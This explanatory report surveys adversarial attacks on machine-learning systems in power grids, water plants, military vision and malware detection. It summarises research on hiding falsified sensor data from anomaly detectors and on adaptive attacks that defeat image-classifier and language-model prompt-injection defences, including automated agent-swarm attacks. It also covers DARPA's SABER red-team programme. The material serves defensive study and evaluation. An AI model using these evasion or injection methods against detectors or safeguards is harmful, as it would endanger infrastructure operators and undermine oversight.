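If the residuals contain no trace of the attack, a detector has to use something else. Hoque and colleagues trained a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, on 1,200 normal and 1,200 falsified sets of readings from a simulation of a standard 14-junction test grid. The forest scored 0.97 on macro-F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1 and averages it over the classes.

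Then they simulated an attacker who could check how suspicious the forest rated each candidate attack, keep the least suspicious, vary it and try again. After eight rounds the score was 0.33, which is what a program that labels everything normal scores when half the samples are attacks. The detector failed even though every attack still had the form *Hc*, which kept the readings physically consistent. In a variant where some lines had no meters, the detector found 26% of the optimised attacks, and 53% after it was retrained on such attacks.

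The forest scored 0.97 even though these attacks leave the residuals unchanged, because it worked from the readings themselves. The falsified states were unusual enough to stand out until the attacker started choosing less conspicuous ones. In a separate experiment, Hoque and colleagues gave detectors only the residuals, only features of the network traffic, or both. At a false-alarm rate of about 6%, these detectors found 6–7% of the attacks, which is no better than chance. A more powerful model would not have helped, because the inputs lacked the information needed to detect the attacks.

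Two tests that follow the estimated state over time are more promising. One compares each new estimate with a forecast from the previous ones. An attacker can defeat it by introducing the error slowly, so that the forecast adjusts along with it. The other checks each estimate against combinations of voltage angles learned from normal operation. Changes in demand move many angles together, so an attacker who shifts one angle alone, however slowly, produces an unusual combination. The table shows the share of attacks each test detected in 50 trials, with thresholds set for about 5% false alarms.

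| Speed of the shift (degrees per step) | 14 junctions, forecast test | 14 junctions, pattern test | 118 junctions, forecast test | 118 junctions, pattern test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

On the larger grid, a patient attacker escapes the pattern test about half the time. An attacker who can move several angles together, as a real change in demand would, may escape it at any speed. The demand data were synthetic, and real demand may be less regular.

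Test scores can overstate how well a detector works even when nobody is trying to evade it. Hoque and colleagues trained a random forest on a public dataset of network traffic and electrical measurements, which they cut into half-second windows. When they shuffled the windows before dividing them into training and test sets, macro-F1 was 0.96. When they trained on earlier windows and tested on later ones, macro-F1 averaged 0.88, and it was 0.80 on the last quarter of the data. Shuffling raises the score because almost every test window has a near-copy in the training set. Even 0.80 may be too high, since each type of attack came from its own recording session and the model may have learned to recognise the session rather than the attack.

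### Hiding an attack on a water plant

Engineers can write down the equations of a power grid, but a water or chemical plant is harder to describe that way. Developers often train a detector on records of normal operation instead. A common choice is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Because it has practised only on normal data, it reproduces normal readings closely and unusual combinations badly. If a pump is running and the flow meter behind it shows nothing, the network will tend to output the flow that usually goes with a running pump. The gap between input and output is the reconstruction error:

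error = (1/n) × Σ (reading − reconstructed reading)², summed over all *n* sensors

The detector raises an alarm if the error, usually averaged over several time steps, exceeds a threshold. One published design sets the threshold so that 99.5% of the errors in the training data fall below it.

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) tried to hide attacks from such a detector. They used BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 sensors, and data from 82 sensors in WADI, a real water-distribution testbed in Singapore. They assumed that the attacker was already disturbing the physical process and could falsify the readings before they reached the detector.

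They compared three ways of choosing the false readings. A replay attack sends old readings from a normal day. A white-box attacker knows the detector completely and keeps adjusting whichever reading contributes most to the reconstruction error. A black-box attacker knows only that the detector works by reconstruction and trains a separate autoencoder on normal plant data to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones. The table shows the share of attack time steps that the detector still flagged. In the last two rows, the attacker can read every sensor but can falsify readings only from one controller's sensors.

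| | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all sensors falsified | 60% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| WADI, all sensors falsified | 68% | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| BATADAL, sensors of one controller | 60% | 36% | 34% | 34% |
| WADI, sensors of one controller | 68% | 64% | 12% | 36% |

The black-box results are the most worrying for an operator, because this attacker needs no access to the detector. On WADI, 16 hours of normal recordings were enough to train the attacker's network. On BATADAL, the same false readings also worked against two detectors with different designs. That makes sense, since the detectors and the attacker's network all learn how the plant normally behaves.

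Erba and colleagues also concluded that replaying old readings makes detection more likely unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors, because the old readings don't match the live ones around them. Their results support this for the simulated network when they chose the falsified sensors by hand, but not in general. When the attacker controlled only the sensors connected to one controller, replay still lowered detection, a lot on BATADAL and slightly on WADI.

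The researchers also ran the detector live on the WADI testbed and disturbed the process in five ways. The detector caught four of the five disturbances, but none when the researchers falsified the sensor readings to hide them. Generating each set of false readings took about 5 milliseconds, fast enough for sensors that reported every 10 seconds. The researchers assumed an attacker would control all the sensors and simulated the falsification without breaking into the network, so the trial gives little indication of how hard that access would be to get.

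Other detectors have similar weaknesses. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) reports that Zizzo and colleagues hid attacks on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, by falsifying an average of 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors. The paper itself studies an attacker who changes only the arrival times of network messages, leaving every value intact, which a check on the values alone would not cover.

### Detectors that fail without an attacker

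Some detectors do so badly on realistic plant data that an attacker would hardly need to evade them. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) tested several on SWaT, WADI and a third industrial dataset, HAI. It reports AUC, the chance that a random moment during an attack gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal moment, so 0.5 is guessing. On SWaT, two detectors called GDN and NSIBF reached a respectable 0.814 and 0.836. But normal operation had drifted since training, so with alarm thresholds taken from the training data, they flagged about 80% of normal moments, enough false alarms that operators would soon ignore them.

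Adjusting the threshold would not fix some other failures. On SWaT, a detector called TranAD scored between 0.391 and 0.428, so it tended to rate attacks as more normal than normal operation. Yet in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026), TranAD found 77% of the attack data on SWaT, slightly more than the paper's own method, although with many more false alarms. The two papers used different measures and procedures, so the figures do not strictly contradict each other, but a utility's impression of TranAD would depend heavily on which paper it read.

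The same 2026 paper reports that its own detector had an F1 score of 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI, the best WADI result of any method it tested. It attributes part of the gap to three of WADI's 15 attacks, which changed the readings by less than the normal noise of the process. No detector that only looks for unusual readings can reliably find a change that small. However, all five detectors in *Where Does Detection Fail?* ranked attacks on HAI well, as did some on the other two datasets, with AUCs between 0.838 and 0.907.

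### Agents that run a power grid

Researchers also train AI agents to help run grids, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Since 2019 the French grid operator RTE and its partners have held competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that the simulated grid had 20 power lines in 2019 and 59 in 2020.

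*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 contest with a robustness track. Each agent had to prevent a blackout for a simulated week while a programmed opponent disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. Every five simulated minutes, the agent could switch connections at substations or change the output of power plants. The organisers tested each agent on 24 weeks it had not seen before. An agent scored 0 for a week if it did no better than doing nothing, 80 if it got through the week, and up to 100 if it also reduced costs.

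The winner, from the Chinese company Baidu, averaged 59.26, and the runners-up scored 46.89 and 44.62. There were 9 weeks out of the 24 that no agent got through, though some of those may have been close to impossible with the actions allowed. In one week, Baidu's agent survived the loss of a major line by taking 20 actions in four hours, in combinations that Marot and colleagues considered beyond a human operator. It then failed after another attack that they thought a human could most probably have handled. They concluded that such an agent is better as an assistant than in sole charge of a grid.

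In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) ran leading agents from this contest and an earlier one, which had no opponent, through both.

| Agent | Opponent available in training | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agent (Baidu) | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| binbinchen (Huawei) | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
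| lujixiang | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| zenghsh3 (Baidu) | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |

Training against an opponent seems to have helped, even in the contest that had no opponent. But some of the difference is probably due to progress over time, because the only agent in the comparison that trained without an opponent was also the oldest. The later teams had more time, and the organisers released the earlier contest's winning code while the later contest was under way.

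The "opponent" is also just a program that trips busy lines at random. According to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), the next edition aimed for roughly one attack a day and did not allow multiple attacks. The organisers made the timing less predictable so that agents could not learn the pattern, but the opponent did not adapt to the agents and never falsified a reading. The contests therefore measure how well an agent copes with broken equipment when its information is correct.

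Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested how an agent performs when the grid is undamaged but the agent's inputs are false. They took an existing agent for a simulated 14-junction grid and averaged its results over 35 runs of up to 28 simulated days. The agent's total reward and the grid's survival time mostly stayed above 90% of normal under random faults, such as missing or wrong readings. They also mostly stayed above 90% when an attacker changed the readings at every step, by up to 10%, to make the agent's best action look worse. Both measures fell below 30% of normal when another attacker used reinforcement learning to choose when to strike and what to change.

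Better timing probably explains only part of that drop. The learning attacker could also replace readings with zero or very large numbers. The nudging attacker could not do this, and a simple plausibility check might catch it. The 10% limit rests on an earlier paper's statement that state estimation cannot detect changes of that size. Tjhay and colleagues did not test this themselves, and Hoque and colleagues' results suggest that altered readings are fairly easy to detect when they are inconsistent with each other. The experiment shows that random faults are a poor substitute for an intelligent attacker in a test, but it does not show how often the attack would succeed on a real grid.

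*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) supports the point about test attacks. On a simulated distribution network with 20 solar installations, an attack that refined its changes over several steps disturbed the controller's calculations more than a one-step attack, even though its changes were less than half as large. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, also found that agents struggle against opponents and identifies the gap between test grids and real ones as a major unsolved problem.

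### What has happened in real plants

Attackers have damaged infrastructure through its computers. Hoque and colleagues cite the digital intrusions that led to large outages on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. Stuxnet, malware that slowed down nuclear centrifuges, is closer to the experiments on water plants because, as Erba and colleagues note, it also sent false readings to the monitoring system to avoid detection. But these attacks targeted conventional control systems, and none is known to have fooled a machine-learning model.

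Utilities came under heavy attack again in 2026. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, describes a wave of cyberattacks in August, and TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports a campaign against American energy, water and agriculture. In both accounts, AI is the attackers' tool, not their target. The attackers got in through familiar weaknesses. Water Online's *SWAN Corner* describes attackers exploiting industrial controllers that utilities had left reachable from the internet, and an industry report summarised in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) identifies outdated software as another weakness.

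There is little public evidence of deliberate attacks on AI components in working plants, but such attacks may still have happened. A utility may not be able to tell whether an attacker fooled a detector or the detector simply missed something, and it has little reason to publish either kind of failure. Such attacks may also be rare, because an intruder who controls a pump's controller can switch off the pump directly, and needs to deceive a detector only if the damage takes time, as it did with Stuxnet's centrifuges.

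The two kinds of attack are connected, though, because Erba and colleagues' single-controller attacker must be able to change what one controller reports, and an intruder who takes over an exposed controller may already be able to do that. On the WADI data, an attacker who could see and falsify only one controller's sensor readings cut detection from 68% to 45% without knowing how the detector worked internally.

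## Why do defences that pass their tests fail against an attacker who adapts?

Hoque and colleagues' detector of false grid data failed once the attacker could try out attacks and keep the least suspicious ones. Defences for image classifiers have failed in the same way since at least 2017. Researchers publish a defence that does well against known attacks, and another team then breaks it with an attack designed for that defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences broken this way. An adaptive attacker learns how a defence works and designs the attack against it, whereas a static test uses a fixed list of attacks.

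### Defences that only hid the slope

An attack on an image classifier usually changes the image in many small steps, guided by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had argued that each would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, which did little to make the model harder to fool.

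Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 20. Changing a pixel from 101 to 102 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attack that relies on it fails. But changing the pixel from 109 to 111 moves the rounded value from 100 to 120, so small changes can still do damage. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, because the rounded picture is close to the original.

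Other defences altered each picture at random, so that the gradient kept changing, or ran it through so many steps of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues got around these too. In all, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The stronger of the other two defences was adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks. A model trained this way still labelled 47% of attacked pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs.

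By 2020 the designers of nearly all new defences tested them against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen of the recent defences they picked. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Other attacks maximised a quantity that poorly predicted whether the model would be fooled, so even a perfect search could have failed. The new attacks were simpler than the designers' own and used only known techniques, so the problem was how designers tested their defences rather than a lack of tools.

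The fact that nobody has broken a defence is weak evidence that it is secure, because researchers may never have tried. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers get little credit for breaking just one defence, so attack papers tend to break eight to thirteen at a time.

### The same result with language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to test twelve defences for large language models. The defences were meant to stop users from extracting harmful answers, or outsiders from controlling a model through instructions hidden in the text it reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

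One defence marks the trusted text, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. They let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. A model trained to resist attacks let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. PIGuard, the most resistant of the add-on detectors, still failed 71% of the time. Keeping a defence's design secret helped only a little. The attack on MELON, a defence that depends on a hidden prompt, succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the design and 95% of the time with it.

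Nasr and colleagues attacked defences using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with many people's combined results, so it does not show that a typical human attacker is better than the search.

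Work published in 2026 has mostly confirmed the finding. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* retested seven of the same defences and again found that good results on fixed attacks can fail to carry over to adaptive ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, in which every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works when the programmer can write down what must not get out, such as a password, but nobody can write a similar rule for whether a picture contains a truck.

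Adaptive attacks are also getting easier to carry out. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues believed that nobody could automate them. In early 2025, the best AI agent in Carlini and colleagues' benchmark succeeded 21% of the time against real published defences for image classifiers. By November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) had used Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, to attack other language models. An army or utility can no longer assume that an opponent without its own machine-learning experts will be limited to old attacks.

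### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training is the best established of the defences that try to make the model itself harder to fool. In slightly simplified form, its objective is:

best *θ* = the *θ* that minimises the average, over all training pictures, of max *ℓ*(*x* + *δ*, *y*, *θ*), over all changes *δ* in *S*

Here *θ* is the model's parameters, *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, *ℓ* is the loss and *S* is the permitted set of changes, as before. Taking the maximum finds the most damaging change to each picture, and taking the minimum adjusts the model to keep the resulting loss as low as possible. In practice, the developer repeatedly attacks the current model and trains it to label the attacked pictures correctly.

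In adversarial training, the developer searches for the input changes that cause the largest error and trains the model on them. The search may miss the worst changes, and a weak search produces a model that resists only weak attacks. Several of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke combined adversarial training with a new idea and ended up less robust than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training also provides no proof that a model is robust, and it helps mostly against the kind of change used in training.

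*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy classifiers lose on ordinary pictures when they are adversarially trained, by comparing 186 such classifiers with ordinary ones. The table gives averages for three of the four tests. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column shows this loss relative to a model of the same or a similar design without adversarial training.

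| Test set | Largest change to any colour value | Models | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, attacked pictures | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps out of 255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps out of 255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 steps out of 255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The CIFAR-100 loss shrinks to 14.0 points when Bunzel counts only exact matches between designs. The averages also include models from as early as 2018. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison correctly labels 93.6% of ordinary pictures and 75.28% of attacked ones. It therefore mislabels about a quarter of the attacked pictures, even though the test is easy, with only ten classes, and the changes are too small for a person to notice.

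Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy on unattacked pictures depends on how often attacks happen. On ImageNet, ordinary models of the same designs average 81.6% accuracy when no pictures are attacked. If every attack fools these ordinary models, the adversarially trained models give more correct answers overall once more than about 15% of the pictures are attacked.

Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for seventeen ImageNet classifiers under a common single attack and under AutoAttack, a standard set of four. For the eleven classifiers that did worst under the single attack, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack. One model scored higher than another under the single attack (48.4% to 46.0%) but lower under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%).

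### A proof that covers very small changes

Randomised smoothing replaces the search for attacks with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard result in 2019. The program makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every colour value. The classifier labels each copy, and the program reports the most common label. Let *pA* be the share of copies that get that label and *pB* the share that get the runner-up. No change to the picture smaller than *R* can then alter the answer, where

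*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale where 0 is dark and 1 is fully bright. The proof works because adding noise to a slightly altered picture produces nearly the same collection of noisy copies as adding it to the original, which limits how much the shares of the vote can change. The program estimates the shares from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated statistical confidence.

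With *σ* = 0.25, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, *R* is about 0.32. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing each of them by one step out of 255, which nobody would see, gives a change of size √150,528 ÷ 255 = 1.52, almost five times as large as the change the proof covers.

Paint can change a picture by far more than *R*. Suppose a patch covers 20 by 20 pixels and shifts each colour value by half the full range. The size of that change is 0.5 × √1,200, or 17.3, which is 54 times *R*. To cover the patch with the same shares of the vote, *σ* would have to be about 13.5. That is more than thirteen times the whole range from dark to bright, and no classifier could find a truck in a picture with so much noise. A designer can instead try to prove a guarantee for a different permitted set, such as any change inside one small square. That might cover a printed patch,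 but not stripes over the whole vehicle.

Smoothing's guarantee does not protect against decoys, because it ensures only that a label will not change, and the label may already be wrong. If a detector mistakes a bomber's outline painted on tarmac for a real bomber, smoothing may guarantee that it keeps making that mistake when the picture changes slightly.

### Proofs about small networks

Formal verification aims to prove, without random sampling, that a network's output stays within limits for every input in *S*. One approach tracks the range of possible values through the network. Suppose one unit computes 2*x*, another computes *x*, the output is the first minus the second, and *x* lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The first unit is at least 0.2 and the second is at most 0.9, so a simple verifier calculates that the output could be as low as −0.7. But the output always equals *x*, so it never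 falls below 0.1. The verifier can't prove this because it ignores the fact that both units depend on the same *x*.

Exact methods keep track of such links but can be very slow. Many networks contain units that act as switches, passing on a positive number and replacing a negative one with zero. If the verifier cannot determine the state of 20 switches, it may have to check up to 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. Image networks have far more switches, so exact proofs are mostly practical for small networks or very small sets *S*.

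This kind of proof suits some industrial controllers better than drones. A small network that sets a pump's speed may have only a few inputs, and an engineer can describe *S* in physical units, for example every tank level between 2 and 4 metres with a meter error of up to 1%. The proof then covers every combination of inputs in *S*, including any that an attacker picks. But an intruder who controls the meter can exceed the 1% limit, and the attackers in Erba and colleagues' work could replace whole sets of readings.

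### What a sound test looks like

Most defences come without a useful proof, so their owners depend on tests. A sound test of the vehicle detector would start with a written threat model and give the testers full knowledge of the detector and its defences. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol of this kind for AI agents. The attacker knows the defence's rules, and the testers measure both how often attacks succeed and how useful the system remains. They need to measure usefulness because a detector that never reports a vehicle cannot be fooled by a decoy, but is also useless. The protocol also states in advance what each outcome would mean, which makes a bad one harder to explain away.

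Testers also have to state the attacker's budget. In the *Agent Swarms* experiments, the most robust language model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but 66% at the full budget. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. That seems right for a defence ministry facing another state. A water company worried about petty criminals might reasonably accept a weaker standard, provided it says so.

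An attack can also fail because it is weak. *RAISED* (2026) tests a defence for AI agents with an adaptive attack that learns from its successes. For most combinations of model and defence, the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from and could not improve. The paper rightly does not count these runs as evidence of robustness, though earlier designers often counted such runs.

Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that an attack is not working properly:

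- An attack with full access to the model does worse than one that can only send it queries.
- A single large step does better than many small ones.
- Random guessing finds damaging changes that the attack missed.
- A larger permitted change does not help the attacker.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the picture without limit.

Software can run some of these checks. *Auto-ART* (2026), an open-source framework, combines more than 50 attacks with an automatic test for hidden gradients. That should catch careless evaluations, but an attacker who adapts is not limited to a fixed list of existing attacks.

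With such checks in place, testers can fix a stopping rule before they start. They stop and call the defence broken if attacks succeed more often than the claim allows. They stop and say it survived if they have spent the budget, the attack shows none of the warning signs, and more effort no longer produces more successes. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

### Testing on a battlefield

Static tests overstate how well a defence works, but laboratory tests that give the attacker full access may also overstate the danger from attacks. One reason to suspect this is that Shrestha and colleagues' printed decal failed in all 21 usable pairs of photographs. DARPA set up SABER to find out. In its 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, DARPA treats laboratory results as an upper limit on what attacks can do and leaves open whether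 attacks reach that limit in practice. According to DARPA's *SABER* web page, nobody has practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

SABER's red team may combine physical methods such as patches, attacks on the model, cyber intrusions and electronic warfare against sensors. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data and links around it. The attack still has to work through the AI, so stealing a copy of the model to design a better patch counts, but taking over a vehicle's steering directly does not. According to the call, the team will get no passwords or model weights in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness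 (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare four levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. The comparison could show how much capturing a drone would help an attacker.

DARPA planned two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle as it crosses terrain. In the second, it tries to make autonomous drones fail their missions. Each exercise has four experiments, and the opening one uses only existing tools, to provide a baseline. DARPA scores the red team as follows:

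effectiveness = 1 ÷ (*θP* × *P* + *θT* × *T* + *θC* × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the three *θ*s are weights. The target is a score 40% above the baseline by the last experiment.

A red team could reach that target without doing any more damage. Suppose the weights are one third each, the vehicle keeps 80% of its speed (*P* = 0.8), and *T* and *C* are both 0.5. The score is 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67. If the team cuts *T* and *C* to about 0.24, the score rises by 40%, to 2.33, although the vehicle is no slower. The measure is not unreasonable, since cheaper attacks are a real threat, but anyone who wants to know how vulnerable the vehicle is will need *P* on its own.

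The exercises also leave out the defenders' response to new attacks. In Ukraine, developers update their software in response to new camouflage. SABER's red team will learn from one experiment to the next, but under the programme's FAQ it will not iterate with the team that supplies the vehicles and drones. DARPA will pass on its findings, but improving the defences is outside the programme.

At least three companies have contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems, and the contract tracker BidPulsar lists a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. BAE's contract began on 1 February 2026, according to HigherGov, another contract tracker. If the 24-month programme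 started that day, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and three of its four experiments were due by the end of November.

DARPA does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish, so the most useful findings may stay secret.

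## What happens when computing power, energy or communications run short?

A drone under jamming cannot send its video to a data centre for processing, so its model has to run on an edge device, a computer on the drone, vehicle or plant itself. The same applies to a substation after a storm has brought down its data line. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* points out that autonomy is most useful to a drone when its connection to the operator, and to any cloud service, fails. Armies and utilities therefore depend on a version of the model small enough to run on an edge device when conditions are worst.

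### What fits on a drone

Most small attack drones fly once, so their computers have to be cheap and light. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a $50–100 guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that combines a camera with a small computer board. A competing kit is about the size of a bar of soap. Developers train small models on small datasets so that the models run on such chips.

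Memory limits the size of the model. A model with 25 million 32-bit parameters needs 100 megabytes for the parameters alone. Every calculation also produces heat and draws power from the battery that turns the propellers. A chip without a fan slows down when it gets hot, so a speed measured for one minute in a cool laboratory may not last through a summer flight.

Slow processing matters because the drone keeps moving while the model analyses each picture. At 100 km/h, the drone covers about 28 metres a second, so if the model takes 0.2 seconds per picture, the drone is steering by a view from 5.6 metres back. At 0.03 seconds per picture, the gap is less than a metre.

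### Four ways to shrink a model

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes three standard methods for shrinking a model. Quantisation stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits allow 16, so a 100-megabyte model that uses 32-bit numbers shrinks to 25 or 12.5 megabytes. Pruning removes connections that contribute little to the output. Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the graded scores of a large "teacher". A fourth method, early exit, saves computation by stopping after a few layers if the model's confidence score is already high.

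All four can damage robustness without lowering ordinary test scores. A connection that matters only for trucks in fog contributes little on a sunny test set, so a developer may prune it. With early exit, an attacker may need to fool only the first few layers.

Most of the recent experiments concern quantisation, and they seem to conflict. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) reports that Costa and colleagues found 8-bit models on edge hardware more robust to some attacks than the full-precision originals, but objects that they only reused existing attacks and ignored weaknesses specific to the hardware. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues the opposite, that rounding errors amplify an attacker's changes by combining with them at each layer.

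In direct comparisons, moderately reducing a model's numerical precision had little effect on its resistance to attack. *AERIAL* (2026) tested models that decode brain signals. Under attack, one of them was right 22.8% of the time at full precision and 22.6% at 8 bits. Attacks designed on the full-precision model worked almost equally well on the 8-bit copy, so an opponent who has only the original can still attack the compressed version. *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026) found that a protected model lost less than 0.01% of its ordinary accuracy at 16 bits. Its resistance to attack fell from 58.3% to 55.3% at one setting of the defence but rose at stronger settings.

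Cutting precision further is riskier. *Recti-Q* (2026) reduced a family of image classifiers to 4 bits, and they lost less than one percentage point on the standard test but did substantially worse on corrupted pictures and unfamiliar styles of image. At 2 bits, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 4.61%. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from comparing different precisions and different kinds of change. An 8-bit model may be about as easy to attack as its original, while a 4-bit model that does well on the standard test may fail on pictures taken in fog.

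Compression can also change why a model gives an answer. Rabbi (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, found that a model's accuracy does not reliably indicate whether its explanations stay stable at lower precision. An engineer who checked that the original model recognises a truck by its shape would have to repeat the check on the compressed version.

### A cheap check that lets attackers skip the expensive one

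Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between computation and robustness in antivirus software in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. Their detector has three stages. The first compares a file with known patterns, which takes hundredths of a second. The second uses a model to examine the file without running it, which takes a fraction of a second. The third runs the program in an emulator and uses another model to judge its behaviour, which can take several seconds.

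The full version sends a file to the emulator unless an earlier stage has recognised it. The lighter versions, which need less computing, also let the middle stage clear files it rates as safe, much like early exit. Some also save training time by training the later models only on files that the earlier stages would pass on. The researchers compared the full version with 36 lighter configurations.

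The full version averaged at least 4 seconds per file, about ten times as long as the others. Without an attack, letting the middle stage decide more cases also improved detection, because the model that judges behaviour is less accurate than the middle stage. The configuration fastest to train caught about 96% of malware with about 1% false alarms. A buyer who looked only at speed and accuracy in the absence of attacks would probably choose it.

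The researchers then altered 700 pieces of malware to evade detection and counted each as missed if any altered version got through. The full version was the most robust against almost every type of attacker. The fastest-to-train configuration did badly because malware that fooled the middle stage never reached the emulator. Its last model was also trained on only 3,373 behaviour reports, compared with 67,611 for the full version, and stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

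Moderate savings reduced detection much less. In the family of configurations that needed the least computation to train, the most robust one detected on average less than 10% fewer attacks than the full version. Ponte and colleagues ran everything on a workstation and altered the files without changing what the programs did, so the exact figures will not carry over to a drone. But the same shortcut exists in any system where a model that needs little computation decides whether a more demanding one examines the input.

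The attacks also slowed the detector, even when it caught them. Altered files were larger and took longer to examine, and those that passed the first two stages triggered the slow emulator.

### Inputs that waste time, and bits that flip

An attacker can also deliberately use up a system's computing time. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) searched for inputs that make a model use as much energy and time as possible. These inputs often made language models use about 30 times as much of both, but slowed image models far less. A drone's vision system is therefore less exposed than a language model that summarises reports in a command post. A time limit on each input contains the damage, but designers must then decide what the system does when the limit expires before it has an answer.

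Hardware faults can harm an AI system even when its inputs are normal. Heat, radiation or an unstable power supply can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1, and some attackers can cause flips on purpose. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* argues that compressed models suffer more, because flipping one bit in the fractional part of a 32-bit number hardly changes it. In an 8-bit whole number, flipping the top bit moves the value by half its range. But a 32-bit number also has an exponent, which sets its scale, and flipping the exponent's top bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Lower precision therefore increases the damage from a typical flip but reduces the damage from the most severe ones. Testers can find out which effect matters more on a particular device by flipping bits in it.

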